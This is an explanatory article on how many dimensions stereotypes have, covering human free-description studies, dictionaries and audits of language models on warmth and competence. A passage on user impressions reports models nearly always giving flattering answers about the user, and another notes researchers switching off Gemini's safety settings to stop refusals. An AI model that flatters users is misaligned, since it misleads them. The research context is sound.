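# How many dimensions do the stereotypes in large language models have?

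## What stereotype dimensions are and three ways to ask how many are needed

Psychologists define a stereotype as a characteristic that people associate with a social category, meaning any group with a shared label, such as nurses, immigrants or the rich. A stereotype may be true or false, flattering or insulting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many of the same associations from the human writing in their training data. Because there are so many possible stereotypes, researchers group them by what they are about and call each group a dimension. "Dishonest" and "trustworthy" belong to the morality dimension, while "rich" and "poor" belong to the status dimension. Psychologists long used two dimensions. More recently, researchers have argued for about fourteen, first in studies of people and then in studies of language models.

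In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) score free descriptions of a group by matching each answer to a set of dimensions. For example, if someone describes Christians as "friendly", "religious" and "liberal", the first word falls under Sociability and the other two under Beliefs, which covers both religion and politics. They give "Mr. Rogers" (the gentle host of an American children's television programme) as an example of an answer that matched none of their dimensions.

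Prevalence is the share of a category's stereotypes that are about a given dimension. Two of the four answers here are about Beliefs, so its prevalence is 50%, against 25% for Sociability. Direction is whether a stereotype is at the high or low end of the dimension. Nicolas and colleagues score high as +1, neutral as 0 and low as −1, so "friendly" scores +1 on Sociability. For Beliefs, they count religious and conservative as high, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. "Religious" therefore scores +1 and "liberal" scores −1, which average to zero, and a reader who saw only that average could miss that half the answers are about beliefs.

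Valence is how negative or positive a word is, whatever its dimension. In the automatic word lists that the three psychologists used, valence runs from −1 to 1, with "friendly" at 0.73, "liberal" at 0.10 and "religious" at −0.03. Direction and valence mostly rise and fall together. For example, "honest" is more positive than "dishonest". But on a dimension like Assertiveness, "confident" and "aggressive" are both at the high end, even though "confident" is positive and "aggressive" is negative.

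Coverage, finally, belongs to a whole set of dimensions (a taxonomy) and is the share of answers that fall into at least one of them:

coverage = 1 − (unmatched responses ÷ all responses)

If one answer out of four is unmatched, coverage is 75%. A word can count towards two dimensions, so the dimensions' prevalences may add up to more than the coverage.

Of these measures, prevalence and direction are the easiest to confuse. On rating scales, Americans give nurses and doctors similarly high marks for both warmth and competence. But when they describe these occupations in their own words, they talk mostly about warmth for nurses and mostly about competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) use this pair in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* to argue that a rating misses part of the stereotype. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components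 of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) similarly criticizes audits of language models for examining direction but not prevalence, which it calls "representativeness".

### Warmth and Competence

The two classic dimensions, Warmth and Competence, come from the Stereotype Content Model. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) starts from two things a person needs to know on meeting a stranger, whether the stranger means well or ill and whether they can act on it. Warmth is the belief about a group's intentions, and Competence is the belief about its ability to carry them out. Fiske and her colleagues argued that many groups get a good stereotype on one dimension and a bad one on the other, and that the good one helps to keep the group in its place. For example, people who think of the elderly as sweet and helpless pity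 them and give them little power. Social psychologists had usually treated prejudice as plain dislike, with bad stereotypes across the board.

In one of the paper's studies, 148 undergraduates each rated about half of a list of 25 groups. They used a five-point scale to rate how friendly, trustworthy, capable, intelligent and so on each group's members are "as viewed by society", with six words for each dimension. A cluster analysis, which puts groups with similar scores together, found all four combinations.

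| Combination | Groups in the cluster | Mean Warmth | Mean Competence | Emotion in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Christians, students, middle-class people | 3.79 | 3.78 | Admiration |
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people, disabled people | 3.73 | 2.28 | Pity |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people, professionals, Asians | 3.23 | 4.29 | Envy |
| Neither | Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 2.42 | 1.97 | Contempt |

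"Not warm" is relative here, because that cluster's mean Warmth of 3.23 is still above the middle of the scale. A fifth cluster of seven groups, including blue-collar workers, gay men, Muslims and Black people, was near the centre on both dimensions and fits none of the four descriptions.

Fiske and colleagues ran a separate factor analysis for each group to find sets of questions whose answers vary together. Each analysis typically returned five to eight factors, and five factors recurred from group to group. Two of these were Warmth and Competence. Another two were status and competition, which the theory treats as causes of the stereotypes, and the team dropped the fifth because it could not measure it reliably. The data therefore contained more than two kinds of variation, and the team used the theory to decide which counted as stereotype content.

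Each dimension also has two narrower parts, called facets. The Warmth scale averages "friendly" with "trustworthy", but people can think of a salesman as friendly and dishonest. Psychologists therefore divide Warmth into Sociability (friendly, sociable) and Morality (honest, trustworthy), and Competence into Ability (competent, skilled) and Assertiveness (confident, assertive). The distinction matters because facets of the same dimension can have different consequences. In *Navigating the Social World*, Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (2021) report that people's overall opinion of someone follows that person's perceived morality more closely than their friendliness, and their ability more closely than their assertiveness. The paper was a collaboration between five proponents of competing models, who agreed on two broad dimensions with two facets each. *Four Facets of Social Evaluation* validates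 a short questionnaire for measuring the facets, using five further studies with 7,972 participants in total.

### Dimensions from judgments of similarity

One of the five rivals was Alex Koch, whose agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model began as an objection to the method behind the Stereotype Content Model. *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (Koch, 2016), a dissertation with a chapter on Koch's work on the model with four co-authors, illustrates the objection with cars. If people rate cars only on the number of airbags and the top speed, every car will fit in a two-dimensional space. The result will replicate reliably, but it won't show whether airbags and speed are what people notice about cars.

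If a study collects only a Warmth score and a Competence score for each group, no analysis of those scores can find a third dimension. A longer questionnaire allows more dimensions, but people can still only answer the questions the researcher thought to ask. The choice of groups also limits which dimensions a study can find. Koch points to an earlier study that used pictures of punks, hippies and senior citizens, among others, and found that people sort groups by whether they are conventional or alternative and whether they are old or young.

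Koch's team tried to leave both choices to the participants. First, 213 Americans each named 40 social groups without being given examples, and the researchers kept the 80 groups that more than a tenth of them had mentioned. Another 843 people each rated the similarity of the two groups in 80 random pairs, out of 3,160 possible pairs, without being told in what respect to compare them. The researchers then applied multidimensional scaling, which gives each group a position in a space so that the distances between positions match the average dissimilarities as closely as possible. The space can have any number of dimensions, so the researchers could measure how much of the variation in the ratings each number retained. One dimension retained 57%, two retained 73% and three retained 81%. The fourth, fifth and sixth together added only seven percentage points.

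Such a map has no labels on its axes. To find out what they meant, the team had 620 more people rate the groups on 24 scales, such as poor to wealthy or cold to warm. Sixteen of the scales fell into three bundles:

- Agency, or socio-economic success: powerful, wealthy, high-status, confident
- Beliefs: traditional or modern, religious or science-oriented, conservative or liberal
- Communion, which is close to Warmth: trustworthy, sincere, likable, benevolent

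The researchers then checked whether each bundle ran in a straight line across the two-dimensional map. The correlation was 0.72 for Agency, 0.90 for Beliefs and only 0.23 for Communion. When people compare groups freely, they seem to consider how successful and how traditional each group is. People found groups near the middle of the map the most trustworthy and likable, and these groups were neither very rich nor very poor and neither very conservative nor very progressive.

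In a second study, 131 people arranged group names on a computer screen, placing similar groups close together, and the same two axes emerged. They emerged again when German students arranged 76 groups that other Germans had named. A flat screen pushes each participant towards two dimensions, but the pairwise ratings had no such limit and produced the same axes.

The number of dimensions in this model is less firm than the axes themselves. Koch chose two as a balance between fit and ease of interpretation, and concedes that a third improved the fit noticeably. In the first study the third might have been Communion; in the second, the team could not say what it was. Nicolas and colleagues also object that distances contain no words, so the researcher still needs a prepared list of scales to interpret the axes and cannot work out what share of people's stereotypes the axes cover. Koch's group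 partly addressed the need for a prepared list by having participants in later studies label the axes themselves, and the labels added nothing that the 24 scales had missed.

The rival researchers now agree more than they did. In their joint paper, Abele and colleagues accept Beliefs as a third dimension that matters in some contexts. *Dimensions of stereotypes about groups* (2025), a review by several of the same researchers, including Yzerbyt and Koch, lists six dimensions in common use: the four facets, plus Status and Beliefs. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske asked people to write down whatever came to mind about a group, and found about fourteen dimensions.

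### Three meanings of "needed"

Two, six and fourteen dimensions are largely answers to different questions. The same data could, without contradiction, require fourteen dimensions to classify what people say, two to reproduce the differences among the groups, and one to predict which groups people like.

Classifying what people say tests a taxonomy's coverage, which is good if few answers are left over. A new dimension is justified if it takes in answers that no other dimension covers. Health, for example, is justified if people keep writing "sick" or "disabled" and those words fit no other dimension. But coverage cannot settle the number of dimensions by itself, because it depends on the range of answers they include, not on how finely that range is divided. Merging Sociability and Morality into Warmth removes one dimension, and splitting Appearance into attractiveness, clothing and body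 adds two, but neither changes coverage. Nicolas and Caliskan acknowledge that their dimensions could always be broken down or combined, and say they wanted a manageable number with enough nuance.

Reproducing differences is a matter of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (variance left over ÷ total variance)

Here a dimension is less necessary if it rises and falls with another. In the undergraduate study described above, perceived status and perceived competence correlated at 0.98 across groups. For two measures on a common scale with a correlation of r, the best single dimension reproduces (1 + r)/2 of their combined variance, or 99% here, so one dimension is enough for both. Coverage would require two dimensions, unless somebody defined a broader one that included both, because "wealthy" and "skilled" describe different things about a person and a dictionary of Ability words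 would not match "wealthy". Conversely, if people called every group hard-working to the same degree, that word would appear often in the lists but explain none of the differences among groups.

The remaining question is how many dimensions help to predict something else, such as how favourably people or a language model evaluate a category overall, or whom they would hire. The usual test is to predict the outcome from a simple measure, often the average valence of the words, and then see whether adding the dimensions improves the prediction. The improvement has to be larger than any extra set of numbers would bring, since additional predictors nearly always fit the existing data a little better. The answer also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Yzerbyt and colleagues link their six dimensions to particular kinds of behaviour towards groups, among them approach, investment, cooperation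 and inclusion, so a dimension that is useless for predicting one of these may be the best available predictor of another. For example, health stereotypes might be a good deal of help in predicting whether people would give a group priority for medical care, even if they don't help predict how much people like it.

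## What people list freely: the human study behind the fourteen dimensions

The fourteen dimensions come from free descriptions of social groups that Nicolas and colleagues collected in four studies with 1,470 participants in total. The first study produced the taxonomy. The later ones tested it with faster answers, more groups and other ways of coding, and checked whether it helps predict attitudes and decisions.

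For the first study, the researchers recruited 400 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They picked 43 groups that Americans had often named in earlier research, such as CEOs, vegans, drug addicts, the elderly and undocumented immigrants. Each participant saw six of these groups, chosen at random, and listed six characteristics for each, using one or two words per characteristic. To get less guarded answers, the researchers promised anonymity and told participants that they did not have to believe what they wrote. They collected up to 14,400 answers and sorted them by computer in two ways.

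### Forty clusters of words

The first way used no prepared list of dimensions. The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, the embedding of "liberal" is similar to that of "democrat", but not to that of "short", because "liberal" and "democrat" both tend to appear near words like "political". A clustering algorithm then grouped similar words into 40 clusters, a number the researchers chose after comparing several statistical criteria.

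Two authors separately read the most typical words in each cluster and gave it one or two labels, then agreed on the final labels. Eight clusters were about Morality, seven about Sociability, six about Assertiveness, five about Ability, four about Status and two about Beliefs. Of the clusters that fitted none of these six dimensions, four were about belonging to some other social group, three about Health, and two each about Appearance, Emotion and Deviance (how unusual or ordinary people are). One cluster held generally positive words, and the authors could not label two others. The counts add up to more than 40 because some clusters got two labels.

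The algorithm returned 40 clusters, and the researchers merged those that seemed to be about the same thing, which left eleven named dimensions. They acknowledge that someone else could have merged more or fewer, and they call their result one of several possible taxonomies. The clustering also left out about a quarter of the answers, because the researchers only used words that had come up at least five times.

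### How the team built its dictionaries

The second way was to look up each answer in stereotype dictionaries, which list the words that belong to each dimension. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) had built these in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. They started from theory, collecting 341 "seed" words that earlier researchers had used to measure the four facets, as well as status, politics and religion, along with the opposites of those words. Then they asked 201 people to describe some of 20 groups and found that the seed words matched only 20.2% of the answers. For example, the list included "thief" but not "robber".

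To fill the gaps, the team used WordNet, a database that links each meaning of an English word to its synonyms, opposites and other related words. The researchers chose the meanings by hand, so that "warm" would lead to words about friendliness rather than temperature, and software then collected the related words. In an example from the guide to SADCAT, the software package the team released, three seed words about wine become 102.

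After the first expansion, the researchers read the answers that still matched nothing, identified further topics in them and expanded those too. Dimensions such as Health and Appearance therefore entered the taxonomy because people kept mentioning them, whereas the four facets, along with Status and Beliefs, were there from the start. The result was 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries.

These dictionaries matched 77% of the original answers. Because the team had built the dictionaries from those answers, it also tested them on answers from 251 new people, and they matched 84%. The new participants described the same 20 groups, however, so this didn't test how well the dictionaries work for other groups. The 43 groups in the 2022 study are a better test of that.

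For that study, the team combined the 28 dictionaries into 14. For instance, politics and religion both went into Beliefs. Strictly speaking, only thirteen are dimensions, because the last, "Other", is a catch-all for family relations, luck, insults, art, science and philosophy.

In one check of whether the dictionaries measure what they are supposed to, 245 people saw six random words from a dictionary and rated how well the words fitted each of twelve themes, on a scale from 1 to 6. Words from the Ability dictionary scored 3.77 for ability and 2.73 for morality, and most other dictionaries did about as well. But Sociability words scored nearly as high for emotion (3.46) as for sociability (3.69), so those two dimensions are not clearly separate.

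The dictionaries are less precise about direction. Participants who described a group in words at the high end of Warmth tended to rate the group high on Warmth too, but the correlation was only 0.36, and for Competence it was 0.30. The team also compared the dictionaries with two people's judgments of 500 obituaries. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.39 for the four facets and Status, and not significantly different from zero for Beliefs.

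Averages over many people agree better with ratings. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, reanalysed the 2022 study's answers about ten occupations, using embeddings instead of word lists. The occupations generally fell in the same order in the free descriptions as on the rating scales, although the correlation for Assertiveness was only 0.53. Farmers came last on Assertiveness in the ratings but second in the free descriptions.

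### Coding three answers by hand

The coding itself is simple arithmetic. Here it is for "friendly", "religious" and "liberal", the three answers about Christians from the earlier example, without the unmatched "Mr. Rogers":

| Answer | Sociability: match | Direction | Valence | Beliefs: match | Direction | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | 0 | – | – |
| Religious | 0 | – | – | 1 | +1 | −0.03 |
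| Liberal | 0 | – | – | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Combined | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0 | 0.035 |

Prevalence is one answer in three for Sociability and two in three for Beliefs. The dashes mark missing values rather than zeros, because a zero would mean that "friendly" is a neutral word about beliefs. The researchers average direction and valence only over the answers that match the dimension. A group that gets one "friendly" and five words about health therefore has the same Sociability direction, +1, as a group that gets six words like "friendly", though its Sociability prevalence is lower.

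### What the answers were about

Together the dictionaries matched 86.4% of the answers in the first study. The table shows the share for each dimension, next to the results of the second study.

| Dimension | Typical words | Study 1 (%) | Study 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | greedy, honest | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Sociability | friendly, mean | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| Ability | smart, uninformed | 15.7 | 18.0 |
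| Assertiveness | determined, lazy | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Emotion | sad, anxious | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Status | wealthy, needy | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Appearance | fat, attractive | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Health | healthy, disabled | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Beliefs | religious, liberal | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Deviance | different, normal | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Occupation | doctor, unemployed | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Other | daughter, science | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Social groups | man, old | 1.6 | 2.7 |
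| Geography | foreign, Mexican | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| No match | 1234, meow | 13.5 | 15.0 |

The four facets of Warmth and Competence are the most common dimensions, so the older model includes what people mention most. But it leaves out a good deal, since about 29% of all matches in the first study were outside the four facets, Status and Beliefs. Because one word can match several dimensions, these figures don't show exactly what share of answers the six dimensions would cover alone, but it must be between 54% and 78%. The other eight categories therefore add between 9 and 32 percentage points of coverage.

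The prevalences fall gradually, with no obvious cutoff. Keeping only dimensions with at least 4% of the answers in the first study would leave nine. The unmatched answers probably don't contain a large fifteenth dimension, though, since the team found that they were mostly idiosyncratic and seldom repeated. How informative the 86% coverage is also depends on how such a figure is produced, which a later section discusses.

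The facets also differed in tone. Ability words were mostly favourable, with an average direction of 0.31, and Morality words were mostly unfavourable, at −0.21. Averaging Morality with Sociability would partly hide how unfavourable the Morality words were, because Sociability was close to neutral. Direction and valence correlated above 0.73 for Sociability, Morality, Ability and Status, but only at 0.41 for Assertiveness and 0.03 for Beliefs.

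Even the order of the top four depends on the task. In the first study, people tended to mention Ability early in their six answers and Sociability late, so the team expected Ability to rank higher if people gave only one quick answer. In the second study, 250 people each gave one quick answer for 30 groups, drawn from a larger set of 87 that included celebrities and libertarians. Ability did move to first among the dimensions, and Sociability fell to fourth. Coverage hardly changed, at 85%, and most of the patterns appeared again in a further study in Spain and Colombia.

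The choice of group matters more. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, a 2026 study of what young Italians associate with Southern Italians, 90% of the answers were about the four facets. The researchers classified by hand any words the dictionaries didn't match, counting "mafia" as low Morality, for example, so the share is somewhat higher than the dictionaries alone would give. In *As warm as competent, really?*, a 2026 study of stereotypes about autism, the four facets covered only 64% of 2,399 listed characteristics, and Morality, the most common dimension in the table above, accounted for less than 4%. Four dimensions may therefore be nearly enough for some groups but not for others.

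Descriptions of individuals add further dimensions. *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures Support High-Dimensional Models of Impression Formation* (Connor, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 300,000 descriptions of 1,000 pictures. It found the four facets again, along with gender, age and race, but also adventurousness, fitness and stylishness, among others. This supports the view that two dimensions are too few for what people say about each other. It gives less support to the particular list of fourteen, since the additional dimensions varied with the material people described.

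### When participants coded their own answers

In the third study, 402 people gave three answers about each of six groups from the same set of 87. For each answer, they then chose the category that best fitted what they had meant. The most frequent choice was "No match", which seems at first to count against the taxonomy.

But the participants saw only six of the taxonomy's dimensions: Sociability, Morality, Ability, Assertiveness, Status and Beliefs. Each had a high and a low option, such as "Friendly/Sociable" and "Unfriendly/Unsociable". None of these options suited an answer such as "sick" or "sad". On average, people put 23% of their answers under "No match", 20% under Ability, 15% under Sociability, 12% under Beliefs, 11% each under Status and Assertiveness, and 8% under Morality. The difference between "No match" and Ability was not statistically significant.

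The dictionaries assigned more than 36% of the "No match" answers, or about 8% of all answers, to dimensions that the team had not offered, such as Appearance or Deviance. If participants could have chosen those dimensions and had agreed with the dictionaries, "No match" would have dropped to about 15%, close to the share that the dictionaries leave unclassified. This is evidence that six dimensions are too few to classify what people say, but it doesn't show that people would recognise all fourteen, because the team didn't ask them to use the other eight.

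Morality's fall to last place is harder to explain. Nicolas and his co-authors suggest that a fixed set of options changes how people respond. The dictionaries may also count too many words as Morality. The Morality dictionary is the longest, with about 2,400 words against 950 for Ability, and a word in it can also count toward another dimension, whereas participants had to choose one category. A person who calls the rich "greedy" may not mean that they are "Untrustworthy/Immoral".

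The team also compared the embedding of each answer with an average embedding for each of the thirteen named dimensions. The four facets again ranked highest. For the seven dimensions without established sets of typical words, including Health, Appearance and Emotion, the team computed the average from the dictionaries, so for these the check is not independent. A further analysis with hand-picked words gave a similar ranking for most dimensions. However, this method cannot show how many dimensions there should be, because every word is somewhat similar to every dimension. For example, "friendly" scores 0.73 on Sociability but also 0.59 on Beliefs.

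### Predicting attitudes and decisions

Participants in the third study also rated each group on scales for the six dimensions, and rated how negatively or positively society views it overall. The team first used these ratings to test whether prevalence adds anything to direction, and found that it does, modestly. The standardised coefficient linking rated Warmth to the overall evaluation was 0.34 when none of a participant's three answers was about Warmth, and 0.43 when all three were. For Competence, the coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.32. How warm a group seems matters more to people who think of the group in terms of warmth. This is a reason to measure prevalence, but it concerns only the two classic dimensions and does not show that more dimensions are needed.

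In a second analysis, ratings of Warmth, Competence, Beliefs and Status explained 47.5% of the variance in overall evaluations. Adding the embeddings of the free answers, which have 512 numbers each, raised this to 54.5%. The researchers used a form of regression that limits overfitting, and they present the gain as preliminary evidence for the additional dimensions.

The seven extra points are fairly weak evidence for the taxonomy. An embedding reflects whether a word is positive or negative as well as what it is about, and the baseline model did not include the words' valence, so some or all of the extra points could come from valence. The researchers note that embeddings also carry other information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. To test the taxonomy, they would have had to add the prevalence and direction of the other dimensions to a model that already contained valence.

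The fourth study tested particular dimensions by having 418 participants each rate how much priority three groups should get in six situations, such as early access to a Covid vaccine. Participants then described each group in four answers and rated it on 13 scales. The team expected the priority ratings in each situation to depend on a dimension with related content. The coefficients below are standardised, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

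| Priority for | Dimension | Prevalence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccination | Health | 0.051* | 0.018 |
| Psychological counselling | Emotion | 0.053* | 0.058* |
| Inclusion programmes | Deviance | −0.022 | 0.197* |
| Protection from unfair immigration stops | Geography | 0.054* | −0.060* |
| Protection from face recognition bias | Appearance | −0.048 | 0.181* |
| Protection from hiring bias | Social groups | −0.043* | not measured |

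Controlling for Warmth and Competence did not change which results were significant. Competence predicted little in most of the situations once the more specific dimension was in the model. Warmth ranged from having no effect to being the only significant predictor. A model with only Warmth and Competence would not obviously predict that participants gave homeless people the second-highest priority for counselling. The extra dimensions can help here, because participants described homeless people with words like "sad" and "desperate" much more than with words about low Warmth.

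Most of the effects are small, however. With a coefficient of 0.05, a difference of one standard deviation in prevalence goes with a twentieth of a standard deviation in priority. The two large effects come from rating scales whose wording is close to the decision itself. For face recognition, the predictive scale was "having recognizable features", while physical attractiveness, the other Appearance scale, predicted nothing. The researchers also expected Appearance to matter for hiring bias, but the hiring result they highlight is for Social groups. Most but not all of the effects appeared again when the study was repeated.

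## Language models rated on warmth and competence alone

Nicolas and colleagues started from people's own words, but researchers who study language models have often given a model the Warmth and Competence questionnaire instead. As in the undergraduate study of 2002, the model rates how society sees each group, using a scale from 1 to 5 and a few words per dimension. The researchers ask each question several times because the answers vary, then average the ratings for each dimension to get the group's position on that axis. If a model rates nurses 5 for "friendly", 4 for "sincere" and 4 for both "capable" and "confident", nurses score 4.5 on Warmth and 4 on Competence.

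The last step is to compare the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same groups. Researchers usually do this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the groups in the same order as people do and −1 if it puts them in the opposite order. Only the order matters, so a model could rate every group a point higher than people do and still have a rank correlation of 1.

Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) carried out an early study of this kind, StereoMap. They adapted the survey questions of Fiske and colleagues, asked the models to explain their ratings, and covered nearly 100 groups defined by characteristics such as age, job, gender and social status. The models' answers correlated with people's. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, accept this as validation of the method but point out that the human surveys included only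 23 groups. Most of the groups in StereoMap therefore had no human ratings for comparison.

*Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) used an older method that involved no questions. It took the words in an existing collection of stereotypes about 24 groups and calculated where those words fell on the Warmth-Competence plane. Most groups landed roughly where psychologists' surveys had put them, but there were exceptions. Words like "dangerous" and "violent" seem to have raised a group's Competence, because they suggest an ability to carry out one's goals, while "poor" and "uneducated" lowered the Competence of Africans. "Poor" is about status, but a plane with only those two axes has to place every word by its Warmth and Competence.

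### Seven groups defined by gender and sexuality

Ostrow and Lopez studied how models describe groups that older surveys had mostly left out. In August 2024 they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, all now several generations old, on women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. Since there were no human ratings for most of these groups, they also surveyed 97 people. Each person rated each group on only one word, so a group's position on the human warmth-competence plane is based on 97 ratings.

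People, GPT and Llama rated the groups similarly. They rated women as warmest and men as most competent, nonbinary people low, and gay men, lesbians and bisexuals close together in the middle. The models' ratings were generally higher, with averages between 3 and 4, while people's averages ranged from 2 to 4. Ostrow and Lopez describe the rank correlations with people as strong for Competence and moderate for Warmth, though with only seven groups a fairly high correlation can arise by chance. Unlike the other models, Gemini tended to give lower competence ratings to the groups it rated as warm.

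The questionnaire used only favourable words, partly because the original survey did and partly because the models often refused to rate groups on unfavourable ones. Gemini refused about a third of all prompts until the researchers switched off its safety settings. A low Warmth score therefore means that a model rated "friendly" as a poor fit for a group, which is milder than calling the group hostile.

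Ostrow and Lopez also asked people and models for keywords describing each group, without giving them a fixed list of words. This task is the most useful part of the study for judging how many dimensions are needed. For nonbinary people, the most frequent human answers were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". For heterosexuals, people wrote "normal" and "natural", and all three models produced "traditional" or "conservative". Nicolas and colleagues would put "normal" under Deviance and "conservative" under Beliefs, two dimensions the questionnaire does not cover.

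When Ostrow and Lopez looked up the keywords in the stereotype dictionaries, only 45% of the distinct words belonged to one of the four facets of Warmth and Competence. This figure counts each word once, whether one person or fifty wrote it, so it doesn't show what share of all the keywords the facets covered. They then used embeddings to assign more words to the nearer of the two dimensions, if the similarity was high enough. Still, the low share suggests that people and models said much about these groups that the ratings could not capture. The models' stories suggest the same. In them, lesbians faced discrimination and villagers condemned a bisexual character, but such hardship doesn't make a person more or less warm or competent. Ostrow and Lopez call the two-dimensional model "reductive" for this reason.

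### Thirty-four Chinese regions

Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, tested more recent models on more groups. They had six models, three Chinese and three American, rate the residents of all 34 of China's provincial-level regions on four Warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four Competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). They collected each of the 272 ratings per model five times. The prompts were in Chinese and asked for the model's own "default impression", whereas the older surveys ask how society sees a group.

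In all six models, regions that scored higher on Warmth tended to score lower on Competence. The rank correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, the only model for which it was not statistically significant. This is evidence for at least two dimensions, because the two scores would rise and fall together if the models only rated regions from good to bad.

By the earlier formula, (1 + r)/2 with the sign of r ignored, one dimension would reproduce 78% of the combined variance at a correlation of −0.56. At −0.16 it would reproduce 58%, not much above the 50% for unrelated measures. These percentages are approximate because the correlations are rank correlations. A single axis running from warm but less capable regions to capable but colder ones would therefore lose roughly a fifth to two fifths of the variance.

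Di and colleagues call this pattern human-like because human stereotypes are often mixed too. According to *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, a study of undergraduates, most groups score high on one dimension and low on the other. But Di and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the 34 regions, so their comparison covers only the general pattern, not which regions people consider warm or competent.

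The models did agree with each other. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.88 for Competence and 0.76 for Warmth. The prompt language, Chinese or English, also made little difference to the order of the regions. The models may agree on Competence partly because they all associate it with economic development. The table gives the rank correlations with three statistics for the 31 mainland regions, averaged across the six models. The last three columns are for a second task, in which the models chose between two candidates who differed only in region.

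| Regional statistic | Warmth | Competence | Education choices | Work choices | Social choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Income per person | −0.31 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Broadband users | −0.21 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The Competence score has a correlation of 0.81 with GDP, so it may reflect perceived wealth as well as perceived ability. In the 2002 undergraduate study, perceived status and perceived competence were almost indistinguishable across groups. The same may be true here, or the models may associate Guangdong with wealth and with ability to different degrees. The eight traits didn't include status, so we can't tell from the ratings which is the case.

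In the social tasks, which were about romance, cooperation and trust, the models favoured people from richer regions (0.72), even though they had rated these people as slightly less warm (−0.31). One might expect Warmth to matter most in such tasks. Either Competence counts for more than Warmth even when a model picks someone to trust, or the choices depend on something that neither score measures. Di and colleagues relate the choices to the economic statistics and not directly to the ratings, so their analysis doesn't show which explanation is right.

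The choices also look more extreme than the ratings. In 37% of model-task combinations, the model always picked one region and never picked another. Forcing a choice partly explains this, since a model with a very slight but consistent preference would pick the same region every time.

### Impressions of individual users

A model can also form an impression of the person writing to it. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked three small open models to write messages as users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Combining 131 Warmth traits with 104 Competence traits produced 274,830 messages per model. Deas and McKeown then showed each model its own messages and asked whether the writer seemed warm or cold, or competent or incompetent.

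When the question was phrased as if the writer were asking about "me", the models did little better than guessing. Their answers matched the original trait 48% to 52% of the time for Warmth and 52% to 57% for Competence, because they nearly always gave the flattering answer. When the question was about the author of a text, accuracy rose to between 60% and 81%. This matters for questionnaire studies in general, because a model's answers depend on whom it seems to be talking about and to. A uniform upward shift like the one Ostrow and Lopez found doesn't change a ranking, but answers that call everyone warm can't be used to rank anyone.

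Deas and McKeown therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The probes recovered the intended Warmth 80% to 90% of the time and Competence 75% to 85% of the time. They mostly beat classifiers that used only the words in the message, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers is a little unfair, because the probes had been trained on labelled examples and the models hadn't. The impressions also helped to predict how highly another model rated the reply and how much the reply hedged.

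This is some of the better evidence that Warmth and Competence matter inside a language model. But Deas and McKeown chose both labels in advance and generated the messages to fit them. A probe trained on messages from rich and poor users, or religious and secular ones, might do just as well, so the result doesn't show that a model's impressions have only two dimensions.

Competence seems to be harder to read from text than Warmth, for people as well as models. Four annotators who compared pairs of the generated messages agreed better with the intended Warmth (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than with the intended Competence (0.60). Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, found something similar in 1,633 pairs of a sentence and the person or group it was about, most of them from political posts on social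 media. Between four and seven people rated each pair for trust, sociability and competence on a seven-point scale. When the researchers split the raters in half, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six language models tested, gave the same rating as people 43% of the time for trust, 44% for sociability and 34% for competence.

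Part of the difficulty may be that an angry post about a politician often contains no information about competence, and raters had to use zero for both "neutral" and "doesn't apply". Questionnaires about groups don't have this problem, which may be why the six models in the regional study agreed more on Competence than on Warmth.

### The case for two dimensions

Researchers keep using two dimensions, even though they leave so much out, because there is broad evidence for them in psychology. Fiske (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, argues that Warmth and Competence appear whether psychologists use surveys, laboratory experiments or brain measurements, and that they appear in many countries. Other researchers have tested the model in Germany, Norway, India and Romania, among other places. *War and Peace and Stereotypes*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on a talk by Fiske,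 mentions two decades of data from students, online workers and representative samples.

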